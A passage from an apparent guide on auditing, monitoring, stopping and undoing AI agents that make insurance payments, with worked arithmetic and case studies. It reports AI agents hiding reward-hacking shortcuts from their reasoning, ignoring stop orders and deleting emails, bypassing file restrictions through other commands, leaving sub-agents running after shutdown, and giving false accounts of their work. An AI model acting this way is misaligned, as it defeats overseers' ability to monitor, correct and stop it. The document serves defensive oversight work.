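$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on everything that came earlier.

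A hash simple enough to work out by hand shows the effect. It starts at zero, and each new hash is the last three digits of the previous hash times seven plus the payment in euros. Suppose the insurer records payments of €4,200, €850 and €3,100, and somebody later changes the €850 to €650 to hide an overpayment.

| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after the change | New hash |
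|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 0 + 4,200 = 4,200 | 200 | 7 × 0 + 4,200 = 4,200 | 200 |
| 2 | 7 × 200 + 850 = 2,250 | 250 | 7 × 200 + 650 = 2,050 | 050 |
| 3 | 7 × 250 + 3,100 = 4,850 | 850 | 7 × 50 + 3,100 = 3,450 | 450 |

If the forger changes only the amount, the stored hash of 250 no longer matches entry 2. If the forger also replaces that hash with 050, the stored hash of entry 3 no longer matches. The forger can recalculate every hash to the end of the chain, so that it ends in 450 instead of 850. To catch this, the insurer has to send the latest hash regularly to somebody outside the forger's reach, such as its external auditor. The auditor can do this check with just the 850 and doesn't need to see the payments.

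With the toy hash, it is easy to alter an entry without changing its hash. Changing €850 to €1,850 leaves the last three digits the same, so the chain would look intact. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

The insurer can use a chain to check that nobody has altered an entry since it last sent out a hash, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded every payment. The insurer can find missing entries by comparing the trail with the bank statement each day. If the bank sent 1,000 payments and the trail contains 998, two payments went out by a route that bypasses the trail.

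### Formats and personal data

An agent's records usually come from several suppliers' software, so a common format is useful. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, has conventions for AI agents. A trace covers a whole task, such as processing one invoice, and consists of spans, one for each step. Each span has a start time, an end time and a link to the step that caused it. The conventions give standard names to details such as the agent, the model and the tool, so an investigator can follow an invoice from the agent that reads it to the agent that pays it, even if different companies built them.

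Engineers designed OpenTelemetry mainly to find faults and slow steps, so the insurer will probably have to add its own fields for the rule that permitted an action and the person who approved the rule. It should also check whether its software keeps every trace. Many systems save space by keeping only a sample, which is enough to measure speed but may leave out the particular payment someone is looking for.

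The conventions omit the full text of prompts and answers by default, partly because it can be sensitive. A law firm's invoice may describe a customer's injuries, and a garage's may include a home address. If the insurer copies every document into the audit trail, it creates a second store of customer data that staff investigating payment errors can open, but without the documents nobody can check what the agent read.

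A reasonable compromise is to store the document's fingerprint and the few values that affected the payment in the trail, and to leave the document itself in the claims system, under its existing access rules and deletion dates. The insurer can then delete a document without breaking the hash chain. Investigators lose some evidence when a document is deleted, because the fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot recreate the original.

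Hashing alone does not protect short, predictable data. Someone who has the hash of a birth date can hash every date in the past century, about 36,500 of them, until one matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this. The result may still count as personal data, so the insurer should not assume that hashing exempts it from the legal limits on how long it may keep records.

### Why the model's reasoning is not the record

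Many models write out their reasoning (often called a chain of thought) before they act. Reading it can be the quickest way for an investigator to find out why something went wrong. If the reading agent had written "the letters look like a country code, so leave them out", nobody would have needed to compare the two entries for the garage. The reasoning can also reveal a problem before any harm occurs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now commonly use a language model to monitor an agent by reading its actions, its reasoning or both.

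The reasoning that a model writes out is text it generates, and nothing ensures that this text matches what the model does. It may omit the factor that decided an action, or give a reason that had no influence on it. Some developers also show their customers only a summary of the reasoning.

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what its reasoning shows. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, unconnected to any production model, that penalised signs of shortcuts in the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.

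If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126. The number it did not mention would have grown from 11 to 46, but anyone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have concluded that its behaviour was improving.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed these mentions, at least in that model. One small run cannot establish how much a commercial model leaves out, and the insurer cannot check how its supplier trained the model. If the insurer trains an agent further on its own invoices, it should score the payments but not the reasoning.

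Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because no test for it existed yet. A monitor that relies on candid reasoning could therefore become much weaker after a model update without anyone at the insurer noticing.

Supervisors may also have less of an agent's reasoning to read. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored a 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change. Taylor and colleagues test models before release to track the properties that make agents possible to monitor. They find that many of these properties are weakening,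 some faster than they had expected.

The insurer should still keep the agent's written reasoning because it sometimes contains useful clues. But no rule should permit a payment because of what the agent wrote about it, and no investigator should close a case on that basis alone. The FSB's June draft advises firms to consider compensating controls where AI is hard to explain. A complete record of the agent's actions is one of the few such controls that would work equally well if the next model wrote no reasoning.

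### Whether people find errors in the record

An accurate record is of little use if its readers miss the problems it shows. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent uses a web browser and displays a trace of its plan, actions, explanations and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at the same time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. The most common fault in the aquarium task, which happened six times, was that the agent estimated the child ticket price because it could not find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive.

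The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks, some with wrong answers. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but a sensible series of steps can still contain a wrong number.

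In the third study, 12 new participants used both the original trace and a version that combined it with the checklist. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original trace and 37 of 48 with the combined version, which is no meaningful difference. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version.

With the new display, participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, though with so few people this could be chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven, up from 3.6. The insurer would not want its clerks to be more confident in payments that should not have been made.

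The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed. The researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so a requirement still got a tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. For invoices, the insurer can do better by having the payment system and the supplier database fill in the checklist, with "unknown" wherever neither has the answer. The display should also list what the agent looked for and failed to find, such as a delivery note. Nobody has tested whether these changes would help staff catch more payment errors, and results from questions about aquarium tickets are at best a rough guide to payments. But the studies don't support the idea that staff will find errors merely because they have a log.

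### Watching the agent while it works

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, outside their task. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access before resuming most of its work.

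#### Signals and thresholds

Somebody should check some events immediately, even if they happen only once. One is an attempt by the payment agent to open files beyond its task, even if the rule program blocked it. Others are a login from an unfamiliar machine and an attempt to reach an outside website.

Missing records can also indicate a problem. The agent takes about 42 steps a minute during an eight-hour day, so a minute without entries probably means that either the agent or the recording has stopped. The trail alone doesn't show which, and an agent that keeps making payments without a record is far more dangerous than one that has crashed.

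Other signals matter only when they are frequent. Suppose that the rule program refuses an average of four requests an hour, independently of one another. Chance alone would produce eight or more refusals in about 5% of hours, so an alert set at eight would give a false alarm about twice a week. An alert set at ten would give one about every three weeks. Real refusals cluster, particularly at the end of the month, so the insurer should compare each hour with similar hours in earlier months rather than rely on this calculation. Other useful quantities are the number of steps per invoice, the share of payments to recently changed accounts and the number of invoices that the agent fails to match.

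#### The false-alarm sum

Monitors can also examine each action individually and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose that 20 of the day's 20,000 actions are bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The numbers of real and false alerts are

$$20 \times 0.95 = 19 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 19{,}980 \times 0.01 \approx 200.$$

The monitor raises about 219 alerts, of which only 19, fewer than one in 11, are real. Its false-alarm rate is just 1%, but good actions outnumber bad ones by 999 to one, so even this small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

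Checking 219 alerts at ten minutes each takes 36.5 hours. A clerk who reviews for six hours a day can check 36 alerts. The next table compares four monitors with that limit, assuming that the clerk picks alerts at random and always recognises a bad action.

| Bad actions caught | Good actions flagged | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Bad actions one clerk finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 219 | 19 | 3 |
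| 100% | 1% | 220 | 20 | 3 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 39 | 19 | 18 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 36 | 16 | 16 |

Even a perfect catch rate would barely help the clerk, who would still have too many false alerts to review. The monitor that catches 80% of bad actions leads the clerk to five times as many of them as the one that catches 95%, because it raises far fewer false alerts. A supplier that advertises only its monitor's catch rate therefore omits the false-alert rate, which matters more.

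#### Ranking and sampling

If the monitor gives each action a score instead of a yes or no, the clerk can review the most suspicious actions first. Suppose the 36 highest-scoring of the 219 alerts include 14 of the 19 real ones. The clerk then finds 14 bad actions instead of three in the same working day, using the same monitor.

The ranking should also account for the money at stake. An alert with a 5% chance of being real, on a change of bank details that affects €80,000 of payments, has an expected loss of €4,000. An alert with a 50% chance of being real, on a €400 duplicate, has an expected loss of €200. Sorting by probability alone would put the duplicate first. Grouping alerts by invoice also helps, because one misread invoice can trigger alerts at several of its 20 steps, and a clerk can settle them together.

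Ranking does nothing for bad actions that the monitor never flagged. For those, the insurer needs a random sample of the other 19,781 actions. If only one of them is bad, a daily sample of 50 has a 0.25% chance of including it, so sampling is a hopeless way of finding isolated errors. It is much better at exposing a monitor that has stopped working. Suppose that a new kind of fault makes 2% of the unflagged actions bad. The chance that a sample of 50 includes at least one is

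$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%,$$

and after three days it is about 95%. A fault that misdirects payments could cost a great deal in three days, so the insurer should sample payments and changes to supplier records more heavily than the reading of invoices.

Clerks should check the sampled actions without knowing whether the monitor flagged them, because they will tend to miss problems in actions they know it didn't flag. This requires mixing a few flagged actions into the sample.

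An agent can finish a harmful action before anyone reads the alert. The database deletion in Cursor took about nine seconds, whereas a clerk who works through alerts in order of risk may take ten minutes to reach the second one. An alert is therefore enough for a change to a postal address, which staff can reverse, but the monitor has to be able to hold a payment until somebody has checked it.

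## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Holding one payment is enough when only that payment is suspect. If the agent itself is faulty, more bad payments will follow, so staff have to stop the agent and then repair the damage it has already done.

### Ways to stop

"Stopping" can mean several different things, and most of them leave something running.

| Stop | What happens | What it leaves | Who may use it |
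|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing new work | The agent finishes the invoices it has started and takes no more | Invoices in progress, including wrong ones | Any clerk |
| Refusing tool calls | The rule program rejects every request from the agent | Payments it has already allowed, and any route around it | Any clerk, or an automatic trigger |
| Cancelling queued actions | The payment system withdraws payments that the bank has not yet carried out | Payments that have left | Any clerk may freeze the queue; the head of accounts payable cancels payments |
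| Revoking credentials | The credential service cancels the tokens and sessions of the agent and its sub-agents | Changes the agent has already made | IT security staff |
| Stepping down to manual work | Clerks process urgent invoices by hand | A growing backlog | The head of accounts payable |

A pause suits a mild worry, such as an unusual number of unmatched invoices. If money may be going to the wrong accounts, a pause is too slow, and staff should work in this order:

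1. Refuse the agent's tool calls. This takes one switch, works from the next request and requires no diagnosis.
2. Freeze the payment queue, then cancel the suspect payments in it.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials, in case it has a route that bypasses the rule program.
4. Move urgent work to clerks, once somebody has checked that the supplier records are correct.

If someone may have stolen a token, revoking it should come first, because the thief may be bypassing the rule program.

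Revocation can also take time to work. The insurer's tokens last up to 15 minutes. If the payment system checks only a token's signature and expiry time, a revoked token still works until it expires, which is long enough for 31 payments worth €125,000. The payment system therefore also has to check a list of revoked tokens. In *Response to Consultation*, a reply to the FSB's draft, fraud specialist Stephen T argues that an agent whose tokens still work has not been deactivated. He wants firms to set a target for how long full deactivation takes once they decide on it, covering every credential, session and sub-agent. He also cites a May 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals, in which 34% named kill-switch protocols as the AI risk their institution was least prepared for.

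Clerks should not need to be sure before they stop the agent. Suppose a needless one-hour stop costs the insurer €1,000 in staff time and complaints, while a fault that misdirects every payment costs €500,000 an hour. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above

$$\frac{1{,}000}{500{,}000} = 0.2\%.$$

If banks returned nine-tenths of the money, the threshold would be 2%, which is still low. The calculation would be different for a hospital or power grid, because stopping a system there can itself hurt people.

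### An agent that did not stop when told to

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about what happened. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the session exceeded the amount of text the model could take in at once. The software compressed the earlier conversation to make room, a process called compaction, and her instruction was lost. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails.

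Yue sent the agent messages ordering it to stop and later posted screenshots of them (Krebs on Security, 2026). She could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it, "like I was defusing a bomb", and end its processes.

The explanation is Yue's own, and she was not certain it was complete. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. Lost instructions are not unusual. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 28 of them, an instruction had dropped out of the model's context, and in 38 the agent had ignored one. A model that followed instructions more reliably would help with the 38 but not with the 28, because in those the instruction was no longer available to it.

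After the deletions, the agent apologised and said it had saved a hard rule to get approval before acting. That rule is another instruction, with the same weakness as the one that disappeared. A stop must work without the agent's cooperation and be easy to reach. Yue stopped the agent by ending its processes, but could do so only at one machine. The insurer's clerks should be able to refuse the agent's tool calls from any computer or phone they use for work.

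The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so testing on it gave false confidence. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". An insurer could make the same mistake by testing its agent on 20 invoices at a time.

### What each minute of delay costs

The invoice agent makes 125 payments an hour, averaging €4,000. If every payment goes wrong, the amount that leaves before the agent stops is

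$$E = r\,v\,(t_n + t_s),$$

where $r$ is the number of payments an hour, $v$ is their average value, $t_n$ is the time it takes to notice the fault and $t_s$ is the time it takes to stop the agent after that. With 30 minutes to notice and 15 to stop, about 94 payments leave, worth €375,000.

| Time to notice | Time to stop | Payments that leave | Value | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 94 | €375,000 | – |
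| 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 78 | €312,500 | €62,500 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 63 | €250,000 | €125,000 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 47 | €187,500 | €187,500 |

Halving the time to notice saves twice as much as halving the time to stop, but only because that delay is twice as long. Each minute of either delay costs about €8,300, so the insurer should start with the minutes that are cheapest to remove, which are often in the time to stop. If a clerk spends ten of those 15 minutes looking for a manager with the authority to act, giving the clerk that authority saves about €83,000 per fault and costs almost nothing.

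A fault that affects only some payments is not necessarily cheaper. Suppose one payment in ten goes wrong, and staff take five hours to notice because the pattern is harder to see. If stopping the agent takes another 15 minutes, about 66 bad payments go out, worth about €262,500. If the fault instead makes the agent pay as fast as it can, the limit of ten payments a minute allows 450 payments in 45 minutes, worth €1.8 million at the average value. An automatic halt is the only practical defence against a runaway agent, since it removes most of the delay in both noticing the fault and stopping the agent.

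### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty automated trading at the American broker Knight Capital lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July, staff installed new code on seven of its eight servers to replace a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so the eighth server ran the old function. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that this function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested the function again, so it kept sending orders without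 stopping.

SMARS sent millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

There had been a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming an error in SMARS, well before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Several other controls were missing:

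- Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault almost at once.
- No automatic limit covered the whole firm. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not block any orders.
- The main monitoring tool relied on a person watching it. It did not display the limits, and it ran late when trading was heavy.
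- Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened, so the firm's main difficulty was stopping the trading. The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function started on those servers too.

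The insurer could easily have repeated this mistake when the reading agent's new model began dropping letters from invoice numbers, because going back to the old model would have seemed an obvious repair. If staff had since adapted the matching software to the new format, the old model might have caused a different fault. Staff should first refuse the agent's tool calls, then look for the cause and test any repair away from live payments.

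Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote live prices. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system.

### Limits and halts in automated trading

The American rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or that appear erroneous. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

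The rule works mainly by blocking orders before they leave the firm, although the SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it malfunctioned. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists mistakes firms still make with their limits, such as setting unreasonable capital thresholds and exempting certain types of order from price controls.

European law is more explicit about stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to:

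- block orders automatically if their price, value or volume is outside set limits, and cap the number of messages they send
- disable a system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on
- generate an alert within five seconds of a relevant event
- be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality"
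- know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows firms to combine several switches and procedures, but a single decision must be able to withdraw all orders, or any subset, at once. Trading venues need a kill function too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so. The insurer could arrange something similar by agreeing with its bank on a telephone number and a procedure for blocking all outgoing payments.

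Much of the reasoning behind these rules for trading algorithms also applies to agents in an insurer's accounts department, although the rules themselves do not. Agents, like trading algorithms, can act faster than people can react, so they need automatic limits. The rule that a machine may stop a system but only a named person may restart it also suits agents well.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Software can check the price and size of an order against numerical limits. It is much harder to write a limit that would catch a harmful email to a customer, because an email has no price or size to check. Agents also sometimes look for another route when a control blocks them, which trading algorithms do not do. In 77 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that general system commands got around the restrictions on an agent's file tools, for example by reading a file that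 the file tool had blocked. A stop for an agent therefore has to cover every route through which the agent can act.

The insurer could also lose a larger share of the money involved than Knight did. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, and its $460 million loss was about 7% of its $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If the insurer pays a fraudster, it has nothing to resell and might lose the whole payment.

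Algorithmic trading and AI are also merging. In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors of algorithmic trading that touches on AI because trading firms increasingly use it.

### Making actions reversible

An organisation has to prepare for reversal before the agent acts. There are four main methods.

A draft is an action that the agent has prepared but cannot complete. For example, the agent writes an email to a garage and a clerk sends it. Drafts provide the most protection, but each one takes somebody's time.

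A holding period delays an action without requiring anyone to look at it. If every payment waits for a time $h$ before it leaves, and staff can cancel it during that time, the exposure falls to

$$E = r\,v\,\max(0,\; t_n + t_s - h).$$

If it takes 30 minutes to notice a fault and 15 to stop the agent, holding payments for 30 minutes cuts the exposure from €375,000 to €125,000. A one-hour hold cuts it to zero, which halving both delays would not do, and garages will hardly notice the extra hour. The hold does not help with faults that take longer to notice, such as a forged change of bank details that goes undetected for a month.

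A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it, called a rollback, returns the system to its state before an action. If the insurer restores the whole supplier database to its state at 8:00, it also loses every correct change that clerks made that morning. If the system also saves earlier versions of each record, staff can instead restore only the records the agent changed. The agent must not be able to delete these copies, because it could then erase a database together with its backups, as the agent in Cursor did.

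A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an old one. Accountants do this when they enter a correction instead of erasing a mistake. If the agent pays a garage's €4,200 invoice twice, the insurer can ask for the money back or deduct it from the next invoice. A compensating transaction often depends on someone else's cooperation, and it rarely restores the earlier position exactly. The garage may have closed, or the bank may charge a fee.

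Developers can write the offsetting action for each step in advance. The usual practice is to undo steps in reverse order, but staff should first repair whatever could cause more harm. Suppose the agent changed a supplier's account number to a fraudster's, paid that account and marked the invoice as paid. Reverse order would restore the account number last, but staff have to restore it before clerks start paying by hand, or the clerks will send the next payment to the fraudster.

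| Action | Preparation | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Draft or short delay | The recipient has read it; a correction is the best remedy |
| Making a payment | Holding period; refund or deduction afterwards | The loss, if a fraudster has withdrawn the money |
| Changing a supplier record | Earlier versions of each record | Payments made while it was wrong, if nobody returns them |
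| Deleting a file | Copies beyond the agent's reach | Work done since the last copy |
| Disclosing confidential data | None; block it beforehand | The recipient still has the information |

Staff can contain some of the losses in the last column, for example by changing a password that an agent has leaked. They have no such remedy if the agent leaks a customer's medical history.

#### What happened in the 290 reports

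Zhong and colleagues collected their reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from software developers' problem logs. In 207 of them, an agent had caused confirmed harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to repair. People rarely report damage they can quickly undo, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

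An organisation cannot rely on an agent to report what needs undoing. In 68% of the cases where the researchers knew the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users noticed the damage at once, but 10% noticed only later.

YoloFS is a file system that makes most of an agent's changes reversible by default. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone until the user accepts it. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed, so the agent can restore an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user for approval before the agent opens sensitive files. The agent cannot accept its own changes or approve its own requests.

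YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code went ahead in ten of the tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the original files were still intact and the user could have rejected the changes.

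On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. OpenAI's Codex did equally well on these tasks without YoloFS, so the main advantage of YoloFS is in recovery.

The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file much easier to spot than it would be among thousands. The researchers also did not test whether real users would have rejected the three damaging changes. Some users probably would have accepted them, since people approve many bad requests in other experiments. YoloFS protects only files and cannot recall an email or a payment. But the insurer can apply the same principle by letting its agent prepare changes that only other software or a person can make final.

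### What stopping costs

A sudden stop can leave work half finished. Suppose the agent has paid an invoice but has not yet marked it as paid when a clerk refuses its tool calls. The next person to open the invoice will pay it again. The insurer can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, based on the supplier and the invoice, and having the payment system reject any number it has already used. Before anyone resumes work, staff should also compare the payment records with the bank's to see which payments went out.

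Stopping an agent can disrupt other processes that depend on it. A garage may refuse to release a customer's car until the insurer has paid, and the finance department may need the day's figures to close its accounts. The European Commission's trading rules require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. The insurer can limit the disruption by stopping only the agent at fault. If that is the payment agent, the reading agent can go on extracting and matching invoices while clerks make the urgent payments.

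Clerks can do only part of the agent's work. If an invoice takes six minutes by hand and two clerks have six hours a day each, they can process 120 of the day's 1,000 invoices. After five days without the agent, the backlog is 4,400. Once restarted, the agent needs about 18 working days to clear it if it handles 250 more invoices a day than usual. Most invoices can wait. The insurer needs a list of the payments that cannot, such as those to small garages that depend on prompt payment and to law firms with court deadlines, and 120 a day may well be enough for those.

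The clerks also have to know how to do the work. Those who joined after the agent took over may never have matched an invoice by hand, and the others' skills fade. The written procedure may describe screens that no longer exist. The European Commission requires trading firms to train staff in their continuity arrangements and to review and test those arrangements every year. This would be a sensible minimum for the insurer.

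Clerks' access to the payment system is easier to overlook than their skills. If the insurer removed their permission to make payments when the agent took over, they will be unable to pay anyone when they have to step in. The insurer could prepare emergency accounts that stay locked until the head of accounts payable opens them. These could have the same payment limits as the agent and require a second clerk to approve each payment, because tired people working through a backlog by hand also make mistakes.

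## Testing whether the controls work

An auditor who only reads an insurer's written procedure learns what limits, reviewers, logs and stop switch the insurer intended to have, but not whether they work. EthicAI, a British company that sells AI assurance, said in its response to the FSB that the draft set the right standard for human oversight but gave firms no test for meeting it. EthicAI would profit from more testing, but it is right that a test is missing. An internal auditor or a supervisor's examiner can fill much of this gap with six tests, run under an ordinary day's workload.

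### Attempting forbidden actions

The first test needs a safe copy of the system, with the same model, permissions and rules but with invented suppliers and no connection to a bank. The insurer's rules cover six kinds of request and three agents, which makes 18 combinations. The tester tries every combination that the rules forbid, then a case on each side of every limit, such as payments of €5,000 and €5,001. The tester also needs to check, in the same way, the triggers for human approval that Reuters reported from the FSB's final text.

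The tester should send these requests directly, using the agent's credentials. If the tester only asks the model to make a forbidden payment, the model may decline, and the test won't show whether the rule program would have blocked the payment.

A separate test is to ask the model to take an action the controls should block. This shows how easily someone can talk the agent into trying, as testers did at the life insurer in DIGIT's report. Testing a fixed rule usually takes one attempt per case, but a model can respond differently each time, so it needs repeated attempts. Even 300 attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%.

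The tester should also introduce faults deliberately. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, suggest injecting corrupted outputs, delayed responses and contradictory results from tools, then measuring whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. At the insurer, the tester could disconnect the supplier database. The rule program should then refuse all payments until the database returns, but if it is badly built, it might find no mismatch and let them through.

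A safe copy can differ from the live system in ways that affect the test results. The tester should compare the versions of the rules and settings in both, then repeat a few harmless attempts on the live system.

### Planting errors among real requests

To measure what reviewers catch, the tester slips known-bad requests into their normal queue. After the reviewer's decision, software must block every planted payment, using a list hidden from the reviewers. The tester can write new cases or reuse old ones. For old cases, Reid and colleagues recommend working out the right answer without time pressure, then comparing it with what reviewers decide under their usual load.

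Planting too many errors at once would distort the result. If the clerks review 1,000 payments a day and ten are wrong, adding 60 errors in one day would raise the share of bad payments from 1% to almost 7%, and the clerks would probably become more alert. Spreading the 60 errors over 20 working days would raise it only to about 1.3%. The tester should include the busy days at the end of the month. The tester should also add some genuine but unusual invoices, because otherwise a clerk who refused everything would get a perfect score.

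Suppose the clerks catch 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80%. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true catch rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate of 0.8, $n$ is 60 and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 68% to 88%.

The insurer had assumed that clerks catch 90% of errors, which would let one of the ten wrong payments through each day. At the measured rate of 80%, two get through, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.2 a day. Clerks who caught 90% would score 80% or lower in only about one test in 70, so the insurer should drop its assumption. One extra wrong payment a day adds up to €1 million over 250 working days, at the average value and before any refunds. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take about 250 planted errors.

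The average also hides differences between kinds of error. Suppose the 60 consisted of 20 wrong amounts, 20 repeated invoices and 20 invoices for repairs that nobody had done, and the clerks caught 19, 17 and 12 of them respectively. Eight of the 12 misses would then be for repairs not done. Checking the same paperwork for longer would not help much with those, but asking the customer whether the car is fixed would.

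Clerks should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when. They should also know that it will use the results to improve the process rather than to punish them, because clerks who fear punishment will warn each other about the planted errors.

### Rebuilding, stopping and restoring

In the third test, someone who did not build the audit trail tries to explain past payments using only the trail. The tester should pick the payments from the bank statement, because a sample from the trail would leave out any payment the trail missed. Reid and colleagues would ask the person to say what happened and why, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. They suggest measuring how accurate the account is, how long it takes and which handovers between agents it misses. The tester checks the answers against the original emails and the bank's records, and with the staff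 involved.

The fourth test is an unannounced stop. On a day when no urgent payment is due, the tester sends a false alert to the clerk on duty, preferably while the head of accounts payable is away. One engineer knows about the drill and can end it if something goes wrong. The tester uses the bank's records to measure the time from the alert until the last payment leaves. To find where the delay arises, the tester also notes when the clerk reacted, when the rule program refused its first request and when the payment system rejected the agent's token. The tester then compares the total with the time stated in the procedure, since each extra minute costs about €8,300 if every payment is wrong.

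A stop can also be incomplete. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running after the agent that started them has shut down, so the tester should look for activity under every related identity. The insurer can then leave the agent off for the rest of the day to see whether two clerks can process 120 invoices a day by hand. EthicAI proposes regular "AI-off" drills of this kind for critical work.

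In the fifth test, the tester damages a record by changing a dummy supplier's account number. The tester then has a clerk correct the same supplier's postal address, and asks staff to restore the account number without losing the new address. Staff should also find every payment that would have gone to the wrong account.

### Looking for rubber-stamping

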